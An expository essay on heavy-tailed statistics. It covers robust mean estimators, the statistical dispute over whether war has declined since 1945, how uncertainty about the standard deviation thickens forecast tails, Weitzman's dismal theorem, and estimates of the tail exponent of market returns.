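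The plot is a useful warning, but it can't reliably show whether a moment is finite. In the 80/20 case the mean exists, yet the largest observation still makes up about 10 percent of the total in a typical sample of 1,000, and about 3 percent in a typical sample of a million. A variable with a very high upper limit can also produce a plot that never settles, even though all its moments are finite.

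Taleb prefers to estimate such a mean by estimating the tail exponent, alpha, and putting it into the formula for the mean, rather than by averaging the observations. For a Pareto distribution, the mean is the minimum times alpha/(alpha − 1). Taleb calls the result a plug-in estimate, or the shadow mean. Every observation helps to estimate alpha, so the analyst need not wait for the rare ones that largely determine the mean. The estimate also accounts for deviations that have not yet appeared in the sample.

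The plug-in estimate works well if the Pareto shape is right, but it is very sensitive to errors in alpha when alpha is near 1. With 1,000 observations and a true alpha of 1.16, the maximum likelihood estimate of alpha has a standard error of about 0.037. Estimates of alpha within one standard error of the true value give means ranging from 6.1 to 9.1. With 100 observations, an estimate two standard errors too low would be below 1 and would imply an infinite mean. The plug-in estimate removes the typical sample mean's tendency to be too low, but it relies on a strong assumption about a part of the distribution that nobody has observed.

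### Median of means

The median of means needs no such assumption. In the version that Lugosi and Mendelson give in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, it requires only independent observations with a finite variance:

1. Choose δ, the acceptable probability of missing by more than the stated margin.
2. Set the number of blocks k to 8 log(1/δ), rounded up, and divide the n observations into k equal blocks without regard to their values.
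3. Calculate the average of each block.
4. Take the median of those averages as the estimate.

By Chebyshev's inequality, each block average has at least a 3/4 chance of being within two of its own standard errors of the true mean. The median can be further away only if at least half of the block averages are, which has probability at most exp(−k/8). With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is therefore within σ√(32 log(1/δ)/n) of the true mean, whatever the shape of the distribution.

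For a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the median of means uses 111 blocks and guarantees a margin of 21 standard errors of the ordinary average, compared with 1,000 for the ordinary average. No estimator can do much better across all distributions with a given variance, because each one misses by at least 3.7 standard errors on some such distribution with a probability of at least one in a million. At 95 percent confidence, however, the ordinary average has the tighter guarantee, at 4.5 standard errors compared with 9.8 for the median of means. The median of means has the better guarantee only when the chance of failure, δ, is below about 0.6 percent.

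The analyst also has to choose δ first, because changing δ changes the blocks and therefore the estimate. Lugosi and Mendelson report that no estimator can achieve the near-Gaussian guarantee at every confidence level if the data are known only to have finite variance. With a finite third moment, a single choice of k can work for a wide range of confidence levels.

Olivier Catoni proposed a smoother method in 2012. The ordinary average is the value around which deviations sum to zero. Catoni's estimate is the value around which they sum to zero after a transformation that makes large deviations count only logarithmically. A distant observation therefore affects it much less than it affects an ordinary average. This method also gives a near-Gaussian guarantee, though the basic version needs a known bound on the variance. *A generalized Catoni's M-estimator under finite α-th moment assumption*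 (2020) extends the approach to distributions with infinite variance.

The median of means converges slowly in the 80/20 case. If the highest finite moment is of order 1 + a, with a below 1, its guaranteed error shrinks as n to the power −a/(1 + a), and *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* proves that no estimator can guarantee a faster rate for all such distributions. In the 80/20 case, a must be below 0.16, so the guaranteed error shrinks more slowly than n to the power −0.138, which is no better than the rate for the ordinary average. The plug-in estimate converges faster only because it assumes a Pareto distribution.

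### Does robust estimation throw away the important part?

Under the heading "Robust statistics is not robust", Taleb objects to winsorizing, which means replacing extreme observations with less extreme ones, because it distorts the expected value. He also objects to treating the observed record as the full distribution. Someone who designs a levee from past floods alone will assign zero probability to a flood worse than the worst on record, even though the record flood must have exceeded the previous record.

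Both objections are sound, and the 80/20 case shows that the first also applies to the median of means. Suppose an analyst divides 1,000 observations into 24 blocks, the number for 95 percent confidence. Most blocks will contain no very large observation, and the median of their averages will typically be a little under 4. The true mean is 7.25 and the typical plain average is about 5, so the robust estimate is typically further off than the plain average. When nearly all the information about the mean of a one-sided distribution is in a few observations, a method that limits their influence will usually underestimate the mean.

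But the criticism doesn't apply to every robust estimator. The median of means uses every observation, and its guarantee is about the true mean, including the tail's contribution. The guarantee holds if the variance is finite and there are enough observations for the margin of error to be useful. In practice, though, the margin depends on σ, which is hard to estimate under heavy tails. An analyst who underestimates σ will state too narrow a margin, however good the estimator is.

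The two sides also often answer different questions. A laboratory that wants the average of a noisy measurement can reasonably use the median of means, but an insurer also needs to estimate the probability of a single ruinous loss.

### War deaths and the long peace

These problems affect the dispute over whether war is declining. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that war and other violence have declined over the long run, a claim partly about deaths relative to population. According to *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*, Pinker emphasizes the role of organized states in reducing the severity of war and promoting reason and empathy. Part of the evidence is the "long peace", the absence of direct war between major powers since 1945.

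Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, replied that the record is far too short. From 565 conflicts between the years 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths, they estimated a tail exponent of about 0.65, which would make the mean infinite. Their maximum-to-sum plots also did not converge. The mean must still be finite, however, because a war cannot kill more people than are alive.

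They dealt with this by transforming the death tolls so that a toll equal to the world's population, then 7.2 billion, mapped to infinity. They fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the transformed data, then converted it back to calculate a shadow mean. For conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths, scaled to today's population, the sample mean was 17.7 million and the shadow mean 36.9 million. Across their thresholds, the shadow mean was 1.85 to 2.88 times the sample mean.

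That ratio depends heavily on extrapolation. Under the paper's fitted parameters, more than half of the shadow mean comes from conflicts that would kill over 19 percent of humanity, a larger share than any conflict in the data killed. Cirillo and Taleb show that removing observations or changing the recorded death tolls hardly affects the tail exponent, but these checks cannot establish that the same power law continues up to human extinction.

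Cirillo and Taleb's argument about waiting times needs less extrapolation. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths were on average 93 years apart. If they occur at random at that rate, the chance of 60 years without one is about 52 percent. Cirillo and Taleb conclude that the data are "not in favor (nor against) a structural change in violence". That conclusion is more defensible than their abstract, which presents their results as at odds with the claim of a long peace.

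The computer scientist Aaron Clauset asked how long the peace would have to last before the record could show a change. His analysis, first published in 2018 and set out in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019), covers 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The fitted tail exponent is about 0.53 (Clauset reports 1.53, the exponent of the density). He counts a war as large if it is in the top quarter by battle deaths, with at least 26,625. There were 19 large wars up to 1939 and only five from 1940 to 2003.

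Clauset then simulated histories in which the distribution of war sizes never changes, keeping the actual starting years of wars and drawing their sizes at random from the full record. About 62 percent of these histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. He also continued the simulations beyond 2003, assuming that real large wars would keep occurring at the postwar rate of one every 12.8 years. The postwar pattern became statistically significant only after another 100 years. University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018) gives the original paper's range as 100 to 140 years. Even with no large wars after 2003, the pattern would become significant only a few decades sooner.

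The 62 percent is the chance of finding such a peaceful stretch *anywhere* in 181 years, which is a demanding test if one already has reasons to suspect a change around 1945. If large wars arrived at random at the overall rate of 24 in 181 years, the chance of five or fewer between 1940 and 2003 would be about 15 percent. That is weak evidence in Pinker's favour, though not significant at the usual 5 percent level. Counting large wars also ignores how far each one exceeded the threshold, so part of the difficulty here is that large wars are rare.

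In *On the Decline of War*, Spagat and van Weezel (2018) criticize both analyses. They complain that Cirillo and Taleb refused to share their data and never tested for a break at a particular date. A model fitted to 565 wars could easily fit the data well despite a real change that affected only the last 65. Spagat and van Weezel then measured war deaths per 100,000 people, moved the possible break from 1945 to 1950 and included civil wars. With all three adjustments, they rejected the hypothesis that nothing had changed.

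The choice between absolute deaths and deaths per person matters a great deal. Clauset objects that dividing by world population assumes that violence grows in proportion to population, and that population has grown so fast that the division nearly always produces an apparent decline. Spagat and van Weezel reply that deaths per person are the right measure of a random person's risk of dying in war. They accept that this risk could have fallen while the process that determines absolute death tolls stayed the same, so their result and Clauset's can both be true.

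Other analyses find a change. Cunen and Hjort (2020), in *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources*, report an earlier study of absolute battle deaths in 95 interstate wars, which used a different heavy-tailed model and put the most likely break at 1950, though 1939 and 1965 were also plausible. *Pi-Change* (2026) found support for the long peace in a wider set of conflicts, using an algorithm whose prior favored breaks at 1914 and 1939. Heavy tails make a change hard to detect, but the result also depends on which wars researchers include, how they measure them and where they look for the break.

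Taleb argues that a few quiet decades cannot establish a decline in violence, but a single observation may justify saying that violence has risen. The latter is right only if it means that the risk was higher than people believed, not that the risk has increased, since an unchanging heavy-tailed process also produces enormous wars. In Clauset's model, which assumes no change, a war at least as deadly as the Second World War has a 43 percent chance of occurring in any 100 years.

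The peace is some evidence of change even before the 100 to 140 years are up. Spagat and van Weezel point out that evidence strong enough to reject the hypothesis of no change after 100 peaceful years would already be fairly strong after 50. Clauset's estimate uses only the sizes and dates of wars, and in Nautilus' *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, he says that a model that also included who fought, where and why might shorten the wait.

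## Uncertainty about the size of the error

Even a forecaster who is certain that the noise is Gaussian should often issue a forecast with heavier tails, because the standard deviation, σ, has to be estimated from a limited record. If the true σ is larger than the estimate, the chance of a large miss rises by much more than it would fall if the true σ were smaller by the same amount.

Suppose the forecast error is normally distributed and the best estimate of its standard deviation, σ, is 1. If that estimate is exactly right, the outcome exceeds the forecast by more than 5 with probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, or about once in 3.5 million forecasts. Now suppose σ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. If it is 1.5, an error of 5 is only 3.3 standard deviations, and the probability of a larger one is 4.3 × 10⁻⁴. If it is 0.5, the probability is practically zero. The average of the two probabilities is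 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, about 750 times the original figure, although the average σ is still 1.

| Outcome exceeds forecast by more than | σ is exactly 1 | σ is 0.5 or 1.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 13.8% | 0.87 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.6% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.135% | 1.1% | 8.4 |
| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 750 |
| 10 | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 6.5 × 10⁻¹² | 860 billion |

This happens because raising σ by 0.5 adds more to the tail probability than lowering it by 0.5 removes. In other words, the tail probability is a convex function of σ. For a Gaussian, the chance of exceeding a level K is convex in σ whenever K is more than 1.41σ. Closer to the forecast it is concave, so a miss of more than 1 becomes slightly less likely. Taleb uses the probability density instead, and says that a Gaussian's tails start at 2.13 standard deviations, where uncertainty about σ begins to raise the density. As an options trader,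 he captured most of the effect of heavy tails by averaging the prices he calculated under two volatilities.

Some of the 750-fold increase comes from extra spread, because the average variance is 1.25 rather than 1. A plain Gaussian with a variance of 1.25 exceeds 5 about 13.5 times as often as the original. The remaining factor of 55 comes from the change in the distribution's shape.

### Scale mixtures

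Statisticians call such a distribution a scale mixture of Gaussians: chance picks σ, then a Gaussian with that σ produces the outcome. Its kurtosis is 3E[σ⁴]/(E[σ²])², which is above 3 whenever σ is uncertain, and 4.9 in the example. (Market volatility that changes over time produces the same kind of mixture.)

The heaviness of the tails depends on how large σ might be. For a Gaussian error X with a known σ, E[exp(rX)] equals exp(r²σ²/2). For the mixture, E[exp(rX)] is the average of exp(r²σ²/2) over the possible values of σ. By the Cramér condition, the forecast is light-tailed exactly when the forecaster's distribution for σ² is light-tailed.

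| Belief about σ² | Tails of the forecast | Finite moments |
|---|---|---|
| One known value | Gaussian | all |
| Several values, or a range with an upper limit | light | all |
| Gamma distribution | light, roughly exponential (the Laplace is one case) | all |
| Lognormal distribution | heavy, but lighter than any power law | all |
| Gamma distribution for 1/σ² | power law (Student t) | orders below the degrees of freedom |

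### The Student t forecast

The last row of the table is the standard Bayesian result. Murphy (2007), in *Conjugate Bayesian analysis of the Gaussian distribution*, derives it using the precision, λ = 1/σ². Suppose the forecaster has seen n independent observations and begins with the usual uninformative prior. The updated belief about λ is then a gamma distribution, with density proportional to λ^(a−1) · exp(−bλ), where a is (n − 1)/2 and b is half the sum of squared deviations from the sample mean. The Gaussian density at a distance x from the centre is proportional to λ^(1/2) · exp(−λx²/2). Multiplying the two and integrating over all values of λ gives a density proportional to

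(b + x²/2)^(−(a + 1/2)).

This is a Student t distribution with 2a, or n − 1, degrees of freedom. Its density no longer has an exponential term and falls as x⁻ⁿ for large x. Uncertainty about the mean also widens the forecast by a factor of √(1 + 1/n). If the forecaster has prior information about σ worth ν₀ observations, the degrees of freedom rise to ν₀ + n.

The table below shows the chance that the next outcome will exceed the sample mean by more than five sample standard deviations. A forecaster who treated the sample mean and standard deviation as exact would estimate this chance as 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ in every row.

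| Observations | Degrees of freedom | Chance of exceeding five standard deviations | Multiple of the Gaussian figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.51% | 18,000 |
| 10 | 9 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,800 |
| 30 | 29 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 55 |
| 100 | 99 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 |

This correction would have mattered for the Federal Reserve's unemployment projection, whose error range came from 20 years of forecasts. If we treat the forecast errors as 20 independent Gaussian draws with a mean of zero, the predictive distribution is a Student t with 20 degrees of freedom. The chance of an overshoot of four error ranges is then about 1 in 2,800, compared with 1 in 31,600 when σ is known exactly. If the errors were correlated and gave only as much information about σ as ten independent ones, the chance would be about 1 in 800. Uncertainty about σ therefore accounts for a good part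 of the gap between the Gaussian and the much heavier-tailed noise that gave 1 in 320.

With 100 observations, the forecast still has a power-law tail, but its tail exponent is 99, and a five-sigma miss is less than five times as likely as under the Gaussian. A tail can therefore meet the definition of heavy and still make little difference at the distances that matter for a decision. The power law also depends on a prior that allows σ to be arbitrarily large. If the prior ruled out every σ above some limit, however high, the same data would give a light-tailed forecast.

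### Errors on errors

Taleb (2012), in *The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past*, argues that this result covers only the easy case. William Gosset, who published the t distribution in 1908 under the name "Student", was drawing samples from a fixed population, so each new observation gave him more information about σ. A forecaster needs the σ of future errors, and more data about the past cannot be used to determine whether the future will resemble it. Taleb cites Harry Markowitz's 1952 theory of portfolio choice as an example of how this uncertainty is usually neglected. Markowitz derived the theory by assuming that means and variances were known, then mentioned at the end that investors would have to estimate them.

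Users can also misunderstand σ. Taleb and Dan Goldstein told investment professionals and finance students that a stock moved by an average of 1 percent a day, up or down, and asked for its daily standard deviation. Almost all answered 1 percent, but if the moves are Gaussian, the standard deviation is about 1.25 percent. Using 1 percent would understate the chance of a daily rise above 5 percent by a factor of more than 100, and collecting more prices would not correct the mistake.

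An estimate of σ therefore needs an error rate. But that rate is also an estimate, with an error rate of its own, and so on without end. Taleb and Cirillo (2019), in *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails*, turn this regress into a tree:

1. Start with a Gaussian whose standard deviation is σ.
2. Multiply σ by 1 + ε or 1 − ε, with equal chances, where ε is the error rate.
3. Multiply each result by 1 + ε or 1 − ε again, and repeat for n layers.
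4. Average the Gaussians at the ends of all 2ⁿ branches.

After n layers, a branch with j increases has a standard deviation of σ(1 + ε)^j(1 − ε)^(n−j). Each layer multiplies the average variance by ½[(1 + ε)² + (1 − ε)²], which is 1 + ε², so the variance of the forecast is σ²(1 + ε²)ⁿ. The average absolute forecast error does not change with the number of layers.

The following table gives the chance of exceeding 5 or 10, as a multiple of the chance when σ is exactly 1.

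| Layers | ε = 0.01, exceeding 5 | ε = 0.01, exceeding 10 | ε = 0.1, exceeding 5 | ε = 0.1, exceeding 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 7 | 146 | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| 10 | 1.3 | 45 | 805 | 9.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| 25 | 1.9 | 3,347 | 5,321 | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ |

Taleb and Cirillo's paper swaps the captions of its two tables, and so attributes the 3.6 × 10¹⁸ to an error rate of 1 percent. Direct calculation gives that figure for 10 percent, as Taleb's 2012 version correctly had it. The swap greatly exaggerates the effect of small error rates. With 25 layers of 1 percent error, the chance of exceeding 10 is still only about 3 × 10⁻²⁰.

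With 25 layers of 10 percent, the chance is about 1 in 36,000, although the variance has risen by only 28 percent. More than 99 percent of that chance comes from the 2 percent of cases in which σ is above 2.6. The whole tree is roughly equivalent to saying that σ is within a factor of 1.65 of its median about two times in three, which a forecaster can say directly without counting layers.

Taleb and Cirillo also consider errors that shrink from one layer to the next. If the first error rate is 20 percent and each later rate is 0.9 times the previous one, the variance converges to 1.23σ² and the fourth moment to 9.88σ⁴. This makes the kurtosis about 6.5, roughly twice the Gaussian value.

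Taleb and Cirillo's main conclusion, which they call the forecasting paradox, is that the future is heavier-tailed than the past. *The Regress of Uncertainty and the Forecasting Paradox* (2025) puts it more strongly, saying that "the future is structurally more extreme than the past". This is right about forecasts but need not be true of events. If the standard deviation of the errors, σ, is either 0.5 or 1.5 and stays fixed, future errors will be just as Gaussian as past ones, and the forecast has a heavier tail only because the forecaster doesn't know which value is correct. Taleb wrote in 2012 that he did not believe rare events were more probable, only that added uncertainty raised the expected payoff from betting on them. Correcting a forecast for uncertainty about σ can also count that uncertainty twice, because if σ varied as much in the past as it will in the future, a long enough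 record of errors already has the heavier tail.

### How far the regress goes

No finite number of layers makes the forecast heavy-tailed in the strict sense. After 25 layers of 10 percent, the largest possible σ is 10.8 times the original, and far enough out the tail falls as fast as that of a Gaussian with this largest σ. The same is true of infinitely many layers in Taleb and Cirillo's example of shrinking errors, where σ can never exceed 6.7 times its starting value. Large misses of any realistic size may still be much more likely than under the original σ, and this is usually what the forecast's user needs to know. But the argument does not show that the forecaster must use a power law.

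Taleb and Cirillo get an infinite variance by assuming a constant error rate and an unlimited number of layers. They write that even a rate of 0.00001 percent is then enough, but at that rate it would take about 69 trillion layers to double the variance. The limit is also a strange forecast, because in most branches the forecaster becomes almost certain of the outcome. If σ starts at 1, then after 1,000 layers of 10 percent its average is still 1 but its median is 0.007. As the layers increase, the chance of exceeding any fixed level eventually falls back towards zero, and the variance grows only because a vanishing share of branches has an enormous σ.

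The tree also doesn't quite model an error on an error, because it multiplies σ itself by a new factor at every layer. If σ may be wrong by 10 percent, and that 10 percent may itself be wrong by a tenth, the possible values are σ(1 ± 0.1(1 ± 0.1)), which run from 0.89σ to 1.11σ. However many times this is repeated, σ never exceeds 1.112 times its starting value, and the variance rises by about 1 percent. Taleb included this version in 2012 and called its effect "very mild". Multiplying σ itself makes the variance grow without limit as layers are added. That is a reasonable model of separate reasons for doubt, such as a short record, a badly chosen period or a change in the economy, but a forecaster can list only a limited number of these.

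Taleb and Cirillo also derive a power law in another way. When many small errors multiply the precision λ, its logarithm is a sum, so by the central limit theorem λ is approximately lognormal. This gives the forecast a heavy tail, but all its moments are finite. Taleb and Cirillo then replace the lognormal with a gamma distribution, which produces a Student t, and describe the gamma as a lower bound because its right tail is lighter. But that right tail contains large precisions, which mean a small σ. Extreme outcomes come from precisions near zero, where the gamma has more probability than the lognormal, so the replacement adds the power law instead of setting a lower bound on the forecast's tail.

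When the uncertainty is about equal to 25 layers of 10 percent, the lognormal gives a forecast with a kurtosis of about 8, while the gamma gives a Student t with 1.16 degrees of freedom, which has infinite variance.

### Who decides where to stop?

Taleb lets a forecaster stop the regress if they state that the stopping point is an assumption statistics cannot justify. He suggests assuming constant error rates for anything that involves the future, and shrinking error rates for ordinary sampling from a stable population. Taleb and Cirillo also let a forecaster stop based on a track record.

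Forecasters should state at which layer of uncertainty they stop, because those who treat σ as exact have stopped at the first layer without saying so. But always adding another layer is also an assumption, and it can have larger consequences. Taleb's rule would have forecasters treat a daily forecast with thousands of recorded errors like a first attempt at predicting something new.

More practically, a forecaster who has published many values of σ can compare each one with the spread of the errors that followed. The typical ratio between them measures the combined effect of all the layers, including mistakes nobody thought of. But it cannot be used to estimate the chance of a ten-sigma miss reliably, because that depends on the few cases in which σ was far too low, and a short record may contain none.

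### Is the bell curve the main problem?

Daniel Davies, a former stock analyst, drew a different lesson from Taleb's argument. In *Black Swans, Fat Tails, and me* (2012), he argued that any tail is hard to estimate, even a Gaussian one, and that how fat it is matters less. Forecasters estimate a distribution mostly from data near its centre, and small errors there become large errors in the tails. He concluded that a little uncertainty about a Gaussian model harms risk estimates as much as a very heavy-tailed distribution does, so changing the distribution is unlikely to improve them.

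One commenter objected that the mean and variance fully describe a Gaussian. Another replied that this is true only when both are known, and that when they are estimated, the forecast for the next observation is a Student t distribution.

The effect of uncertainty about σ depends on how large the uncertainty is. If σ is 0.9 or 1.1 with equal chances, the probability of exceeding 5 rises about fivefold. Student t noise with three degrees of freedom and the same variance as the original Gaussian raises it about 5,500-fold. A "little bit" of uncertainty is therefore not equivalent to very heavy tails, but a lot of it can be. For example, someone who has seen only four Gaussian observations should forecast the next one with exactly a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom. For a single outcome, accounting for uncertainty about σ can thus give the same forecast as switching to a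 heavy-tailed distribution.

They differ when there are many outcomes, and Davies has the stronger case there. An average of 100 errors, with σ again either 0.5 or 1.5, shows the difference. If each error has its own randomly chosen σ, the high and low values of σ mostly cancel, and the average is too high by more than five expected standard errors about 5 times in a million. If all 100 errors share one unknown σ, there is no canceling, and this happens about 215 times in a million, the same as for a single error. A forecaster who fitted a heavy-tailed distribution but treated the errors as independent would miss this larger risk.

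Davies makes a similar point about correlations, where he thinks model uncertainty does even more damage. His example is the 2007–9 collapse of collateralized debt obligations, which are securities backed by pools of loans. He says it isn't obvious whether the correlation between defaults had changed, whether analysts had always misjudged it, or whether one faulty model had failed everywhere at once.

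Davies also rejects the idea that crashes come from any probability distribution. He regards them as individual historical events, which economists should try to understand through theory. That is a good reason to look for causes, but a bank deciding how much capital to hold still has to judge how likely a crash is. The bank can express that judgement as a predictive distribution without assuming that crashes happen at random.

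### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman applied the same mechanism to climate change. Economists often compare the cost of cutting emissions now with the discounted expected value of the damage avoided. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Weitzman argued that heavy-tailed uncertainty can easily outweigh the effects of discounting. Under the conditions of his "dismal theorem", the expected loss has no upper limit, so standard cost-benefit analysis no longer works.

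Let Y be the logarithm of future consumption. In a standard economic model, the value of one extra unit of consumption is proportional to exp(−ηY), where η measures aversion to risk. If Y is Gaussian with a known σ, the expected value is finite. If σ is unknown and the predictive distribution for Y is a Student t, the Cramér condition fails and the expected value is infinite for every positive η. More data do not change this, because even a Student t with 1,000 degrees of freedom has no finite exponential moments.

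Whether the infinity matters depends on how extreme the outcomes that produce it are. Suppose that η is 2 and the scale of Y is 0.1, so that consumption typically varies by about 10 percent. With 29 degrees of freedom, the contribution of worse outcomes shrinks until consumption has fallen to about one three-millionth of its central value, then starts to grow. An economist could reasonably ignore anything beyond that point. With three degrees of freedom, the contribution starts to grow once consumption falls below 14 percent of its central value, which would be catastrophic but is conceivable. The theorem is therefore most relevant where evidence is scarce, as Weitzman believed it was for climate change.

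Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the structure of uncertainty and on risk aversion. *Testing the dismal theorem* examined it empirically by estimating how heavy the tails are in calculations of the social cost of carbon, the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon. Of three widely used models of the climate and the economy, two did not support the theorem, and the third supported it at low discount rates with most ways of estimating the tail. Previously published estimates gave it qualified support.

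This is stronger evidence about the models than about the climate, because a model whose inputs have upper limits may be unable to produce an unlimited loss, however uncertain the real damage is. Weitzman (2011) said that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities, and his argument does not depend on the loss being infinite. If allowing for poor evidence about σ makes the estimated probability of a severe loss a thousand times higher than the best estimate suggests, that alone can change a cost-benefit calculation.

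## How heavy the tails of market returns are

Exchanges have recorded prices for more than a century, so financial markets are one of the few settings where researchers can estimate a tail from tens of thousands of observations. They usually study returns, the change in the logarithm of a price over a fixed interval such as a day. Since the late 1990s, most estimates have put the tail exponent (alpha) of stock returns near 3. Researchers still disagree about whether the tail follows a power law and how much of its heaviness comes from changing volatility.

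### From cotton prices to the cubic law

The Gaussian model of returns goes back to Louis Bachelier in 1900. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot challenged it in 1963 with data on cotton prices. According to *On the nature of the stock market*, he found that daily and monthly returns fitted a Lévy stable distribution with an exponent, alpha, of 1.7. Distributions in this family keep their shape when independent copies are added, and all except the Gaussian have power-law tails with an alpha below 2. The economist Eugene Fama reported about the same alpha for stocks in 1965. If alpha is 1.7, the variance is infinite, and a price change ten times as large is only about 50 times as rare.

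In 1998, Gopikrishnan, Meyer and colleagues reached a different figure in *Inverse Cubic Law for the Distribution of Stock Price Variations*. They took about 40 million five-minute returns from the 1,000 largest US companies in 1994 and 1995, and divided each company's returns by their standard deviation. Between 2 and 100 standard deviations, the chance of a return exceeding a given size fell as a power law, with an alpha of 3.1 for gains and 2.84 for losses. With an alpha of 3, the "inverse cubic law", a return ten times as large is 1,000 times as rare. On artificial data, their method correctly gave an alpha of 3 for a power law with that exponent and infinity for an exponential tail.

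The two results mostly describe different parts of the distribution. *Empirical Distributions of Log-Returns* reports that a Lévy distribution fits returns well only up to perhaps four standard deviations. It adds that researchers who found an alpha near 3 used only the largest returns, which become rare more quickly than a Lévy distribution predicts. But an estimate above 2 does not completely rule out Mandelbrot's model. In *How We Tend To Overestimate Powerlaw Tail Exponents*, Taleb (2012) cites simulations by Rafał Weron in which samples from Lévy distributions made the tails look lighter than they were.

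Recent studies using different methods still find values of alpha near 3. In *Time-Varying Tails*, Li and Peng (2026) use a version of the Hill estimator, which infers alpha from how far the largest observations exceed a high threshold. *Kernel Density Estimation by Spectral Decomposition* (2026) applies the Hill estimator to individual stocks as well as indices. *Estimating the tail index of Pareto-type distributions from geometric records* (2026) uses only days that set a record or came close to one. *Retained hidden excess generates memory in price-limited markets* (2026) fits Student t distributions to 13 stock indices and adopts three degrees of freedom as its benchmark.

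| Source | Data | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Mandelbrot, 1963 | cotton prices, daily and monthly | 1.7 |
| Fama, 1965 | stocks | about 1.7 |
| Gopikrishnan and colleagues | 1,000 US companies, five-minute returns, 1994–95 | 3.1 for gains, 2.84 for losses |
| *Kernel Density Estimation by Spectral Decomposition* | three US market indices and ten large stocks, daily, 2005–24 | 2.5 to 3.5 for losses |
| *Estimating the tail index of Pareto-type distributions from geometric records* | Dow Jones Industrial Average, daily, 1985–2025 | 3.1 to 3.3 |
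| Li and Peng | S&P 500, daily, 1990–2026 | 3.3 for losses |

With an alpha near 3, returns have a finite variance, contrary to Mandelbrot's model, but an infinite kurtosis, which makes the variance hard to estimate. Squared returns have a tail exponent of 1.5, so if returns are independent, the typical error in a variance measured from n returns shrinks as n to the power −1/3. Halving that error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for Gaussian returns.

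These estimates are less precise than they look. Gopikrishnan and colleagues attach an error of only 0.03 to their estimate of 3.1, but the thousand stocks they used rise and fall together, so the records are not independent. For the Dow, the narrowest 95 percent interval runs from 2.8 to 3.8 and the widest from 2.4 to 4.3. Even these intervals assume that days are independent, when large returns tend to cluster. *Empirical Distributions of Log-Returns* cites a 1997 study by Kearns and Pagan, who found that in simulated markets with very persistent volatility, the standard error of the Hill estimator can be seven or eight times the textbook value.

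*Financial Return Distributions* (2021) describes a model by Xavier Gabaix and colleagues that could explain a tail exponent of 3. In the model, trading volume has a tail exponent of 1.5, and a trade moves the price in proportion to the square root of its volume. A price move then exceeds x when volume exceeds a multiple of x², which has a probability proportional to x to the power −3. However, the same review lists many assets whose exponent differs from 3 or whose tails do not follow a power law, and concludes that the cubic pattern is not a law, which seems right. Three is a good default for a large stock or index, but someone who needs the exponent of a particular asset still has to estimate it.

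### The largest day in Taleb's data

In *Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant*, Taleb (2008) collected daily prices for stock indices, currencies, interest rates, metals and other commodities, which he believed covered about 98 percent of tradable volume. His text mentions 38 series, but his table lists 43. For each series, he calculated the fourth-power version of the maximum-to-sum ratio, which is the share of the sum of the fourth powers of daily returns that came from the day with the largest move.

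| Series | Years | Largest day's share | Kurtosis, 1 day | Kurtosis, 10 days | Kurtosis, 66 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | 46 | 0.94 | 160.3 | 22.6 | 10.2 |
| S&P 500 | 56 | 0.79 | 38.2 | 7.7 | 5.1 |
| Crude oil | 26 | 0.79 | 29.0 | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| Nikkei | 23 | 0.72 | 52.6 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Swiss franc | 38 | 0.05 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Gold | 35 | 0.04 | 11.9 | 14.5 | 16.6 |
| Wheat | 49 | 0.02 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 6.9 |
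| Median of all 43 | | 0.12 | 7.8 | 5.7 | 4.5 |

Taleb gives the expected share for 10,000 Gaussian days as about 0.006, though direct calculation gives about 0.009. Wheat has the lowest share of the 43 series, and it is still well above both figures. In seven of the series, a single day supplied more than half of the total.

Kurtosis uses the fourth power of each return's deviation from the mean, so a single day also accounted for most of the measured kurtosis in each of those seven series. For the S&P 500, that day was almost certainly the crash of 19 October 1987. Without it, the kurtosis of the 56-year record would be about 9 instead of 38.2. Li and Peng's data begin in 1990, after the crash, and have a kurtosis of 13.8. The difference between 38.2 and 13.8 mainly reflects which days each record includes.

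A longer record would not solve the problem if alpha is 3. The sum of fourth powers then grows roughly as n to the power 4/3, where n is the number of returns, and the measured kurtosis grows roughly as n to the power 1/3. Ten times as much data therefore roughly doubles the measured kurtosis. If the returns are also independent, the largest one contributes about 40 percent of the sum of fourth powers on average, however long the record.

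The median share in Taleb's table is only 0.12, which suggests that many of his series are less extreme than that. Their alpha may be nearer to 4, or clusters of volatile days may spread the total over several large returns. Taleb's test shows convincingly that kurtosis is a poor measure of market risk and that these returns are not independent draws from one Gaussian. But a high share in a few series does not prove that kurtosis is infinite in all of them.

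### Do longer intervals restore the bell curve?

A return over 66 trading days, or about three months, is the sum of 66 daily returns. If the daily returns were independent and had a finite variance, their sum would be approximately Gaussian by the central limit theorem. Taleb claims there is "no evidence of 'convergence to Normality'" and that the tails seem to stay heavy when daily returns are added together.

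Taleb's table does not support a claim that strong. Kurtosis is lower for 66-day returns than for one-day returns in 37 of the 43 series, and the median falls from 7.8 to 4.5. In eight series, the 66-day kurtosis is at or below the Gaussian value of 3.

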